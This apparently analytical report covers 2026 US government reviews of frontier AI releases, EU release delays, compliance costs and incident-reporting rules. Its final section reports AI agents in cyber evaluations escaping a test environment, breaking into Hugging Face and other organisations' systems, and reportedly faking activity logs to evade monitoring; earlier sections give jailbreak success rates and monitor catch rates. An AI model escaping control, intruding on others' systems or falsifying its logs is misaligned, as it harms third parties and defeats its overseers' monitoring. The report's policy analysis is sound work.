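OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its release. It thought it might have to stagger the launch but did not expect the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released the three versions of GPT-5.6, Sol, Terra and Luna, to around 20 companies.

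Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested the limited preview and describes the partners as companies "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios reported that the government had approved the partners. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government had asked for the staggered release. According to Techopedia, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval, which would be more than a request.

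OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because the process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It accepted the preview as the best way to get to a wide release within weeks.

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

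It is much less clear what OpenAI changed in those 13 days. Nextgov asked whether the company had altered the models before their wide release and got no reply. OpenAI reported dedicating more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to automated searches for universal jailbreaks, but it gave that figure on the first day of the restricted preview, so most of the work must have come before then.

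Some of the human testing overlapped with the preview. Four private red-teaming groups started on 3 June and worked for more than a month, and before the public launch OpenAI fixed everything they found. The extra time probably allowed more of these fixes. However, OpenAI does not say which fixes it made during the preview, or identify any that US officials demanded.

The finished safeguards were stricter than those on earlier models. OpenAI estimates that Sol's block about ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity. For Sol and Terra, it added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another system checks it. On a set of hacking tasks, OpenAI's best universal jailbreak succeeded 83% of the time with blocking switched off and 10% of the time against the safeguards in place early in testing. That particular jailbreak stopped working after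 further repairs.

Other attacks still worked. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks it received, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. On a deliberately difficult set of cyber examples, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk activity, compared with 94.8% for biology.

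### Did the government apply one standard?

| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's action | Binding export controls | Request for a limited preview |
| Access during the restrictions | Nobody at first; some US organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June | About 20 companies at first |
| Wait for public access | 19 days from the order to Fable 5's return | 13 days from the preview to wide release |
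| Extra US government testing | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | CAISI tested further during the preview |
| Known change to safeguards | New classifier for the reported technique | More jailbreak fixes; none publicly tied to a US demand |

The two outcomes are hard to reconcile if the government was judging models by how easily people could defeat their safeguards. The government forced Fable 5 off the market over a technique that, according to Anthropic's evidence, unlocked only routine defensive work. GPT-5.6 became available to the public two weeks after the preview began, even though UK AISI expected testers to find more universal jailbreaks.

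One possible explanation is that Mythos 5 was, by Anthropic's own description, the stronger hacking model, so a breach of its safeguards could do more damage. Another is that OpenAI had judged GPT-5.6 to be below the company's "Critical" level, because the model found flaws and parts of exploits but did not complete an attack on a well-protected target by itself. Officials may also have learned from the first case. But no published standard would have let companies predict either decision.

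Axios reported that, in the Fable case, industry and government had not agreed on how severe a jailbreak had to be to cause alarm. One source familiar with the dispute thought that a standard for this might have prevented the export controls.

Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Assessors score four things:

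- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily someone can obtain the technique.

Assessors add the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing that existing tools don't, the scoring stops at CJS-0, so the result depends on when the assessment happens. A jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have rated as serious in 2021, before other tools could detect it, but would rate CJS-0 today because scanners look for it.

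Under this scale, the Amazon finding would apparently also rate zero, because Anthropic found that other available models could do the same things. That rating makes sense if the company's tests are right. But Anthropic drafted the scale after losing access to its own product over this finding, so its partners and the government need to check the scoring rules carefully. Comparing each model only with those already on sale could also let risk rise gradually, because each release makes the next one look less unusual.

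### The unpublished framework

The government had promised a more regular process by August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Leading companies discussed it at the White House the next day.

Some details of the review come from people close to the process. The government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs access in detail, according to Nolan, and the developer's own staff may face limits on using it during the review. The thresholds and the list of trusted partners are not public.

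The secrecy created a problem for companies outside the meeting. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published. On 3 September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that the group Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the undisclosed framework.

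Classifying the threshold makes it harder for developers to train models to pass the government's hacking tests, and it might avoid revealing which weaknesses worry US intelligence. Those reasons don't justify hiding the timetable, the choice of partners or the way a company can contest a result. Publishing those rules would let a smaller lab prepare for a review without revealing any classified test questions.

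In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October and asks whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework would give labs an American reviewer, but a ban on sharing could exclude UK AISI, one of their most productive testers. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI then worked to fix.

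### GPT-6 Astra and the autumn releases

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a hard early test of the new arrangement. On 7 August, three days after the White House meeting, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. The company slowed development and planned more testing and security before any release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay.

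OpenAI gave its own framework as the reason. By 1 September it had more evidence, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. During testing it found two such flaws and combined them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

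OpenAI released Astra in stages from 3 September. A limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved the most powerful cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes several safeguards for the launch. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better and to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company had flagged as potentially high-risk. It also began monitoring Astra's own actions for harm whenever outside customers had the model use tools. The overview links the stronger cyber protections to the "Critical" rating and does not mention a government review.

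Such a review may still have happened. Astra reached its first outside users 27 days after news of the delay, which would fit a 30-day review, but would equally fit OpenAI taking a few weeks to build safeguards. A review would also have given officials a chance to influence the list of trusted partners, but OpenAI already had its own access programme.

California law may be another reason for the delay, though OpenAI did not cite it. SB 53 sets no tiers, but it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI might therefore have broken state law if it had skipped the protections its framework required for a "Critical" model.

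Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out in November, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic, Google and Meta also announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's launch. Anthropic's June commitments seem to cover models like Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so there is some reason to expect that it showed them to officials. The commitments aren't evidence that a review took place, however. Because the framework and its list of covered models are secret, outsiders can't tell how long any review lasted or whether it led to a new safeguard.

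### Is this licensing in all but name?

Critics argue that labs now need permission, despite the executive order's promises. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Conner also uses the term "de facto" licensing. The White House disputes this description. Shortly before GPT-5.6's wide release, officials said that they had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

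The critics have a strong case on Mythos 5. The government banned foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic says it restored the model to some US organisations after "the US government's approval". A company that needs approval to supply its product is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. In some ways it is worse off, because a normal licensing law would set criteria in advance and usually offer an appeal. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and warned developers to consider whether they needed to control access by nationality.

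GPT-5.6 is a less clear case. OpenAI faced no published order and could in principle have refused the government's request. But it had just seen a rival lose its main new product overnight, and Lutnick had reportedly called to warn against a public launch. Under that pressure, a request could restrict the release almost as effectively as a legal requirement. Altman later called the process "very productive", but he had good reason to be polite because OpenAI's next model would face the same officials.

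The White House's description fits Astra better. OpenAI delayed the model under a policy that predates the executive order, informed the government, and released it in tiers like those it already used. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, so a developer can release one without the review. A general licensing system would not normally exempt a whole class of products that could carry similar risks.

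Official pressure may succeed without leaving evidence. A lab that expects officials to object can delay a model or drop a feature before it submits anything, and both sides can then truthfully describe the release as the company's decision. The clearest test of the White House's account would be a lab releasing a covered closed model against officials' advice. If the lab suffered no retaliation, that would support the account more than any number of releases that officials were happy with.

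The available evidence therefore supports a limited version of the critics' claim. In June the government controlled access to Mythos 5 and at least heavily influenced access to GPT-5.6. Since August it has had a regular process that could work like licensing, but outsiders don't know whether a lab can ignore it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI where the public can question it. Anthropic has also asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, through a durable and transparent process. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and appeals might resemble licensing more than the present scheme does. Engineers would also know before a launch what they had to build, whereas Anthropic's staff found out only after theirs.

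## Do the rules delay releases or raise costs?

The US government's interventions in June 2026 delayed two labs' models by a few weeks. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reported that technology companies increasingly give EU rules as the main reason they launch products late in Europe or not at all. Past releases partly support this claim, but the main obstacle was privacy law rather than any rule about frontier AI safety.

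### How often Europe waits

The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI compared each model's availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States. When a model reached the EU or the UK later, or not at all, GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

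The labs released most models on time. They delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). Those counts add up to roughly the 68 cases in the dataset, so a model held back from both markets probably counts as two cases.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine others seem to have had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

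Meta held back about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. The other three together must therefore have held back less than 11% in the EU.

Counting releases gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship, so it also matters whether Europeans had to wait for the best model available, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. People in the UK never had to wait, and people in the EU waited once, when the web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. Even then, European developers could build products with the model from the same day as Americans.

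Delays have generally become rarer. GovAI suggests that this is because the labs have built up their compliance teams and have more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators have clarified how privacy law applies to language models. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four labs delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK.

### Similar laws, different delays

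The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how companies use personal data, caused most of the regulatory delays. The main difficulty was training on such data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more obstacles than text models.

Britain has kept broadly the same law since leaving the EU, so the gap between 11% and 7% probably comes more from how regulators apply the law than from its text. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, for example, Meta planned to release a multimodal version of Llama in the UK but not in the EU, and it blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment.

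Judith Arnal of the Centre for European Policy Studies attributes the difference to slower regulatory clarification in the EU. Britain quickly decided that Meta could train on its users' public data under "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent, while the European Data Protection Board took months to issue an opinion. GovAI also cites slow clarification, along with more aggressive enforcement.

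The same could happen under the AI Act. A lab that can't find out whether its risk assessment is adequate may delay a release, even if the assessment would have passed. How quickly the AI Office answers questions could therefore matter as much as what the Code of Practice requires.

### Has the AI Act delayed anything?

GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed releases. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the eight-year dataset, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end. We can therefore infer little from this finding about how labs behave now that they risk fines.

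The method could also miss some delays, because it uses the American launch as the baseline. If a lab postponed a launch everywhere to finish its EU Model Report, GovAI's comparison would show no delay. For the same reason, it can't detect a worldwide delay caused by California's SB 53.

The causes are uncertain too. A company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame regulators for a product that wasn't ready, while another may not disclose its legal doubts. One example, from outside the dataset, is the dispute over Apple's Siri AI. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports Apple's claim that EU regulators rejected every proposal for launching it on iPhones and iPads under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The EU blamed Apple, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), so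 anyone coding this case from public statements would have to choose which account to believe.

The EU's Code gives labs little reason to delay a launch by months, since they don't need approval to release a model and can sometimes finish the Model Report afterwards. A long delay would more likely come from a lab deciding that its model was too risky to release, and the Code is meant to cause delays of that kind.

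There is little evidence from after August 2026. At first, only selected US organisations could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which kept it from Europeans. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* attributes the restriction to the model's capabilities.

GovAI had already noticed this pattern in the spring, when labs gave models such as GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos only to chosen organisations. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that US export controls in June shut out even cyber defenders in partner countries. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier to European access than regulation.

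### What compliance costs

Much of the research on the AI Act's costs concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which have their own set of duties. In 2024, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that bringing such a system into compliance would cost about $600,000, plus another $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. This estimate does not cover a lab's work preparing a Model Report. The Code gives no figure and says only that dealing with systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

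The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) does cover general-purpose models. The think tank estimated the cost of complying with a strict draft by the European Parliament, not the final Act, and counted only work beyond what labs already did. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it assumed that five extra staff would work full-time for three months on internal evaluations: three in operations and law, and two red-teamers or research scientists. This work would take a third longer with each tenfold increase in compute.

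It also assumed that outside evaluators would charge $3,000 a day and that 90% of the largest models would fail their first evaluation and need a second.

| Cost per model | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluations | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
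| Total compliance cost | €0.8 million | €1.0 million | €1.4 million |
| Total investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The compliance cost in euros rises with the size of the model, but investment rises much faster. The same duties therefore take up a larger share of investment for a developer near the bottom of the range than for a leading lab.

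These shares are probably too low, because The Future Society charged the full price of the chips to a single model, although a lab can reuse them for the next one. It also left out the revenue a lab would lose if compliance delayed a launch. The documentation figure is based largely on the Commission's 2021 estimate for high-risk systems, so it may not apply to general-purpose models. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, though it chose cautious assumptions elsewhere, including San Francisco salaries.

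Even so, the estimate would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion for the largest models. If compliance cost ten times as much, it would come to about €14 million on an investment of €2 billion, or 0.7%.

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that trained models using more than 10^26 operations or owned very large computing clusters. The companies would have had to describe their training plans, security and red-teaming results. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the bureau estimated the burden in hours rather than money, at 5,000 hours a year for all the companies combined, and thought there were at most 15 of them.

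CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, replied that the implied average of 333 hours per company "vastly underestimates" the work, but gave no figure of its own. It asked that companies report only once or twice a year and have 60 days rather than 30 to answer follow-up questions. At 2,000 working hours a year, 333 hours is about two months of one person's time, and even ten times that would occupy fewer than two full-time employees. Trump cancelled the underlying executive order four months after the proposal.

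The bureau estimated the cost of reports rather than tests, so its figure is a better guide to the cost of SB 53 than to that of the EU Code. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other labs already followed, which implies that the law adds little to their costs.

When enforcement of the AI Act began in August 2026, some developers had not yet done all the paperwork it requires. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* assesses 39 public summaries of training data and counts another 20 as missing. A survey of companies' spending so far would therefore understate the cost of complying in full.

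### Could AI do the compliance work?

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI will make compliance much cheaper. They expect AI agents to take over many of the tasks that safety rules require, including evaluations, red-teaming, incident monitoring and transparency reports. Agents could also track changes in the law and correspond with regulators. OpenAI, for example, has already automated a search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

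Other costs and delays would remain. An agent can't physically guard a data centre, and some red-teaming needs people. Automation also can't shorten a waiting period fixed by law. An AI system might finish its own tests overnight, but a lab that followed the EU Code's example would still give its evaluators 20 business days.

O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally take opposite sides on how much to regulate AI, propose tying a rule's start date to the falling cost of compliance. A legislature would pass the rule now, but it would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. They call this an "automatability trigger".

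Their example is a law that would fine people for exporting, without authorisation, the weights of models that give novices substantial help in engineering a pathogen. Testing for this now depends heavily on human experts, which a large lab can afford more easily than a small one. The law would therefore start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test:

- wrongly flagged no more than 1% of harmless models and missed no more than 1% of dangerous ones
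- cost at most $10,000 per model
- was available to every covered company on fair terms
- produced a summary that people could easily check.

Compute thresholds spare small companies by exempting them from the law. A trigger would instead limit costs for every company the law covers. It would also give developers a reason to build compliance tools, because they would know a market was coming.

A model capable of helping with a pathogen could arrive before a tool that can test for that ability cheaply. The law would then have no effect when it was most needed. O'Keefe and Frazier accept this risk and say the choice depends on whether policymakers would rather regulate too early or too late. They also warn that someone could misuse the automated test as a training signal for a dangerous model.

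The 1% limit on missed models would also be very hard to verify. Suppose officials try the test on n models that they know to be dangerous, and it catches them all. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1%, they need:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

Far fewer than 299 independent models are known to be this dangerous, and creating them for the purpose would be reckless. The sample wording leaves the decision to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion", so officials could accept weaker evidence. Companies and the public would then argue over whether the law should have taken effect. A trigger seems better suited to paperwork, such as incident forms, where mistakes are easy to spot and less harmful.

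### Does compliance take researchers away from safety work?

Critics also worry that compliance work will occupy the few people who can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. While these people are writing to regulators, they aren't looking for new flaws. O'Keefe and Frazier note that such opportunity costs are harder to observe than direct spending and may grow over time.

Under The Future Society's assumptions, two researchers would each spend 5.3 months on internal evaluations of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Another would spend half their time helping outside evaluators for three months per round, with an average of 1.9 rounds. The total is roughly 13.5 months of researchers' time per model, so a lab that released four such models a year would need four or five researchers for the work.

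Compliance also looks more expensive as a share of labour costs than as a share of total investment. The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs for GPT-4, about €1 million, was 0.22% of the total investment but 2.5% of a year's labour costs. By comparison, O'Keefe and Frazier cite a finding that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on all its regulatory tasks.

But much of this time would go to safety work. A researcher who tests a model because the Code requires it may find a danger that the lab would otherwise have missed. The Code's rules on resources for evaluators could also help safety teams get computing power and engineers that they would otherwise have to compete for. Time is wasted when researchers repeat a test without learning anything new, or rewrite the same results for several governments.

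There is little direct evidence on how often compliance work takes researchers away from safety research. Anthropic said much of its framework for SB 53 evolved from practices it had followed for years, which suggests that the law did not greatly change its researchers' work. However, Anthropic had endorsed the law and was already doing more than many developers. CCIA complained about the number of hours compliance would take, but not about who would work them. Neither Anthropic's account nor CCIA's complaint establishes whether labs produced less safety research after the rules began. If duplicate reports turn out to be the main problem, governments could accept a common format without dropping any of the tests.

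## What must labs monitor and report, and did the rules work in the 2026 incidents?

Frontier AI rules require labs to monitor models in use for harm and report serious incidents to the authorities. The first big test of these duties came in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems during evaluations. California officials said the OpenAI case fell outside the state's reporting law, and a leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog.

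### Who must report what, and how fast

The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Signatories to the European Commission's Code of Practice, which sets out these duties in more detail, must monitor their models after release, for example by collecting users' feedback, paying people who find flaws, and searching code repositories and public forums for signs of misuse. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the model so that outside testing continues after release.

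Signatories must also follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give customers and others a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). An incident report covers the timeline, the harm, the model's part in it, the corrective steps and the root cause. The developer updates the report every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final version within 60 days afterward.

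The deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm. According to the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025), the time limit runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, even if the developer has only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused it.

California's SB 53 requires reports of a "critical safety incident", which the California Legislature defined as any of the following:

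- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour.

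The report can be brief, giving the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can file one too. SB 53 has no separate monitoring duty, but a large developer's safety framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Davis Polk says the reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the summer's incidents.

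| Rule | Trigger | Deadline or frequency | Recipient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: monitoring | A systemic-risk model is on the market | Continuing | AI Office, through updates to the Model Report | European Commission |
| EU Code: incidents | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | European Commission |
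| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | 5 days | Same | European Commission |
| | Death of a person | 10 days | Same | European Commission |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | California Legislature |
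| | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | California Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Davis Polk |

None of these reports is public, and California exempts them from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will summarise them for the legislature each year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027.

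### What a lab needs in place

To meet a deadline of a few days, a lab must already have logs, a way to detect trouble in them, a process for sorting alerts, and a named person who decides what to do.

Labs need to keep logs before an incident happens. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission reasons that early signs are often scattered, and easily lost or overwritten by the time a developer hears of any harm. Anthropic's experience supports this. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of 141,006 stored evaluation runs that found three intrusions. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third, so the intrusions might never have come to light without the stored runs.

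A person or program also has to read the logs in time. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but it did not run them on the evaluations that went wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic generally checked only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished.

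OpenAI was weakest at sorting alerts. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, the company took the affected service offline and made repairs, then resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. The leaders in charge of the response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' actions.

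The person in charge must decide whether to stop the model and whether the law requires a report. Engineers can usually make the first decision, but the second depends on legal definitions. California's form includes a question about why an incident qualifies, so someone has to compare the facts with the statute before answering. The law firm BCLP notes that the EU's Code suggests clear responsibilities for systemic risk, with senior managers overseeing them where appropriate.

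The deadlines also start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a lab that monitors less closely gets more time to report. The Code limits this problem by requiring signatories to monitor their models. California relies on whatever monitoring each large developer has promised in its own framework.

### When did the labs know?

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | January for one case; April or later for three others | Date not public |
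| Detection | First security alert on 27 June; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 24 July; January case found in August | Date not public |
| Affected organisations told | 20 July | From 27 July | Date not public |
| Authority told | Yes, according to a spokesperson; date not public | None named | Not public |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July; January case in September | 5 August |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network started the investigation that traced the intrusion to OpenAI's own agents.

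OpenAI connected the two events within about a day of that alert and went public a day later. But its response came more than three weeks after the 27 June alert. During that time, the agents entered dozens of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data.

OpenAI's posts do not give a date on which the company notified an authority. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

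Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behaviour with OpenAI's permission. Their review covered only behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, so it excluded the late-May warnings. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the two organisations also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how effectively the company responded. California's attorney general has opened an investigation that could cover the late-May warnings.

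Anthropic began its search and stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. In the most serious one, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In August the company found that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases of similar severity.

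Much less is known about Meta. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites people familiar with the matter who said that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed an intrusion on 5 August. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a spokesperson blamed a configuration error by Irregular, an outside testing company. Irregular had also built the evaluations in all four of Anthropic's cases.

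US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta to provide a time-stamped account of the incident and to say whether it had told any federal agency. She requested answers by 7 September. Her need to ask shows that the existing rules had made little information public.

### Why California's law did not apply

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The case clearly falls outside three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and the damage was far below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk.

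The fourth kind, deception of the developer, is harder to rule out. The law's exception for safety evaluations appears only in this fourth definition and covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so it is narrower than KQED and Mission Local suggest. OpenAI's test measured whether models could exploit software flaws, and was not designed to find out whether they would deceive OpenAI or get round its controls.

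There is also some evidence of deception: Mission Local says METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. If they did so to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, the case would meet part of the definition, but the deception would also have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that loss-of-control incidents are possible with today's models. This supports the argument that the risk increased, but the law does not define how large an increase is "material".

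The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the text also allowed a different one. A published explanation would help other labs, because the same question will come up whenever an agent tampers with its records without hurting anyone.

Anthropic's cases fit the definition less well. The company found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions and reported no injuries. Too little is public about Meta's case to say firmly whether it fits, but the public facts include no injury and no deception of Meta.

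The vetoed SB 1047 used a broader test that would have covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for strengthening SB 53.

A broader definition that required labs to report every escape attempt could overwhelm a small state office with trivial cases, because labs run huge numbers of tests and models often try things they shouldn't. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But a rule could leave out failed attempts and still cover a model that enters another organisation's systems without permission. Such a rule would have covered all the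 intrusions described here.

New York's shorter deadline would not solve this problem, because it makes no difference to an incident that the law doesn't cover.

### What Brussels heard, and when

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from "a company blog post". He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

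The EU's Code fits the incident better than California's law because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. OpenAI, which signed the Code, found evidence of its models' involvement on 20 July, so a report was due by 25 July if the duty applied.

Benifei's complaint therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the rules. The company published its post on 21 July, four days before the deadline. Officials could have read about the incident there first even if OpenAI later filed a report on time, and no public record shows whether it did. The EU could prevent officials from learning of incidents this way by requiring labs to notify the AI Office no later than they tell the public.

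OpenAI could also have disputed whether it had to report at all. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, but doesn't mention cyberattacks. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, which raises the question of whether the Act covers unreleased models. But the incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had put on public sale on 9 July.

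Anthropic, another signatory, identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 29 July, the day before its public post. If the incidents counted as serious breaches, Anthropic should have reported them to the AI Office before publishing the post. Meta declined to sign the Code when it appeared in 2025, so it would have had only the Act's general duty to report without undue delay, and only if the Act covered its model.

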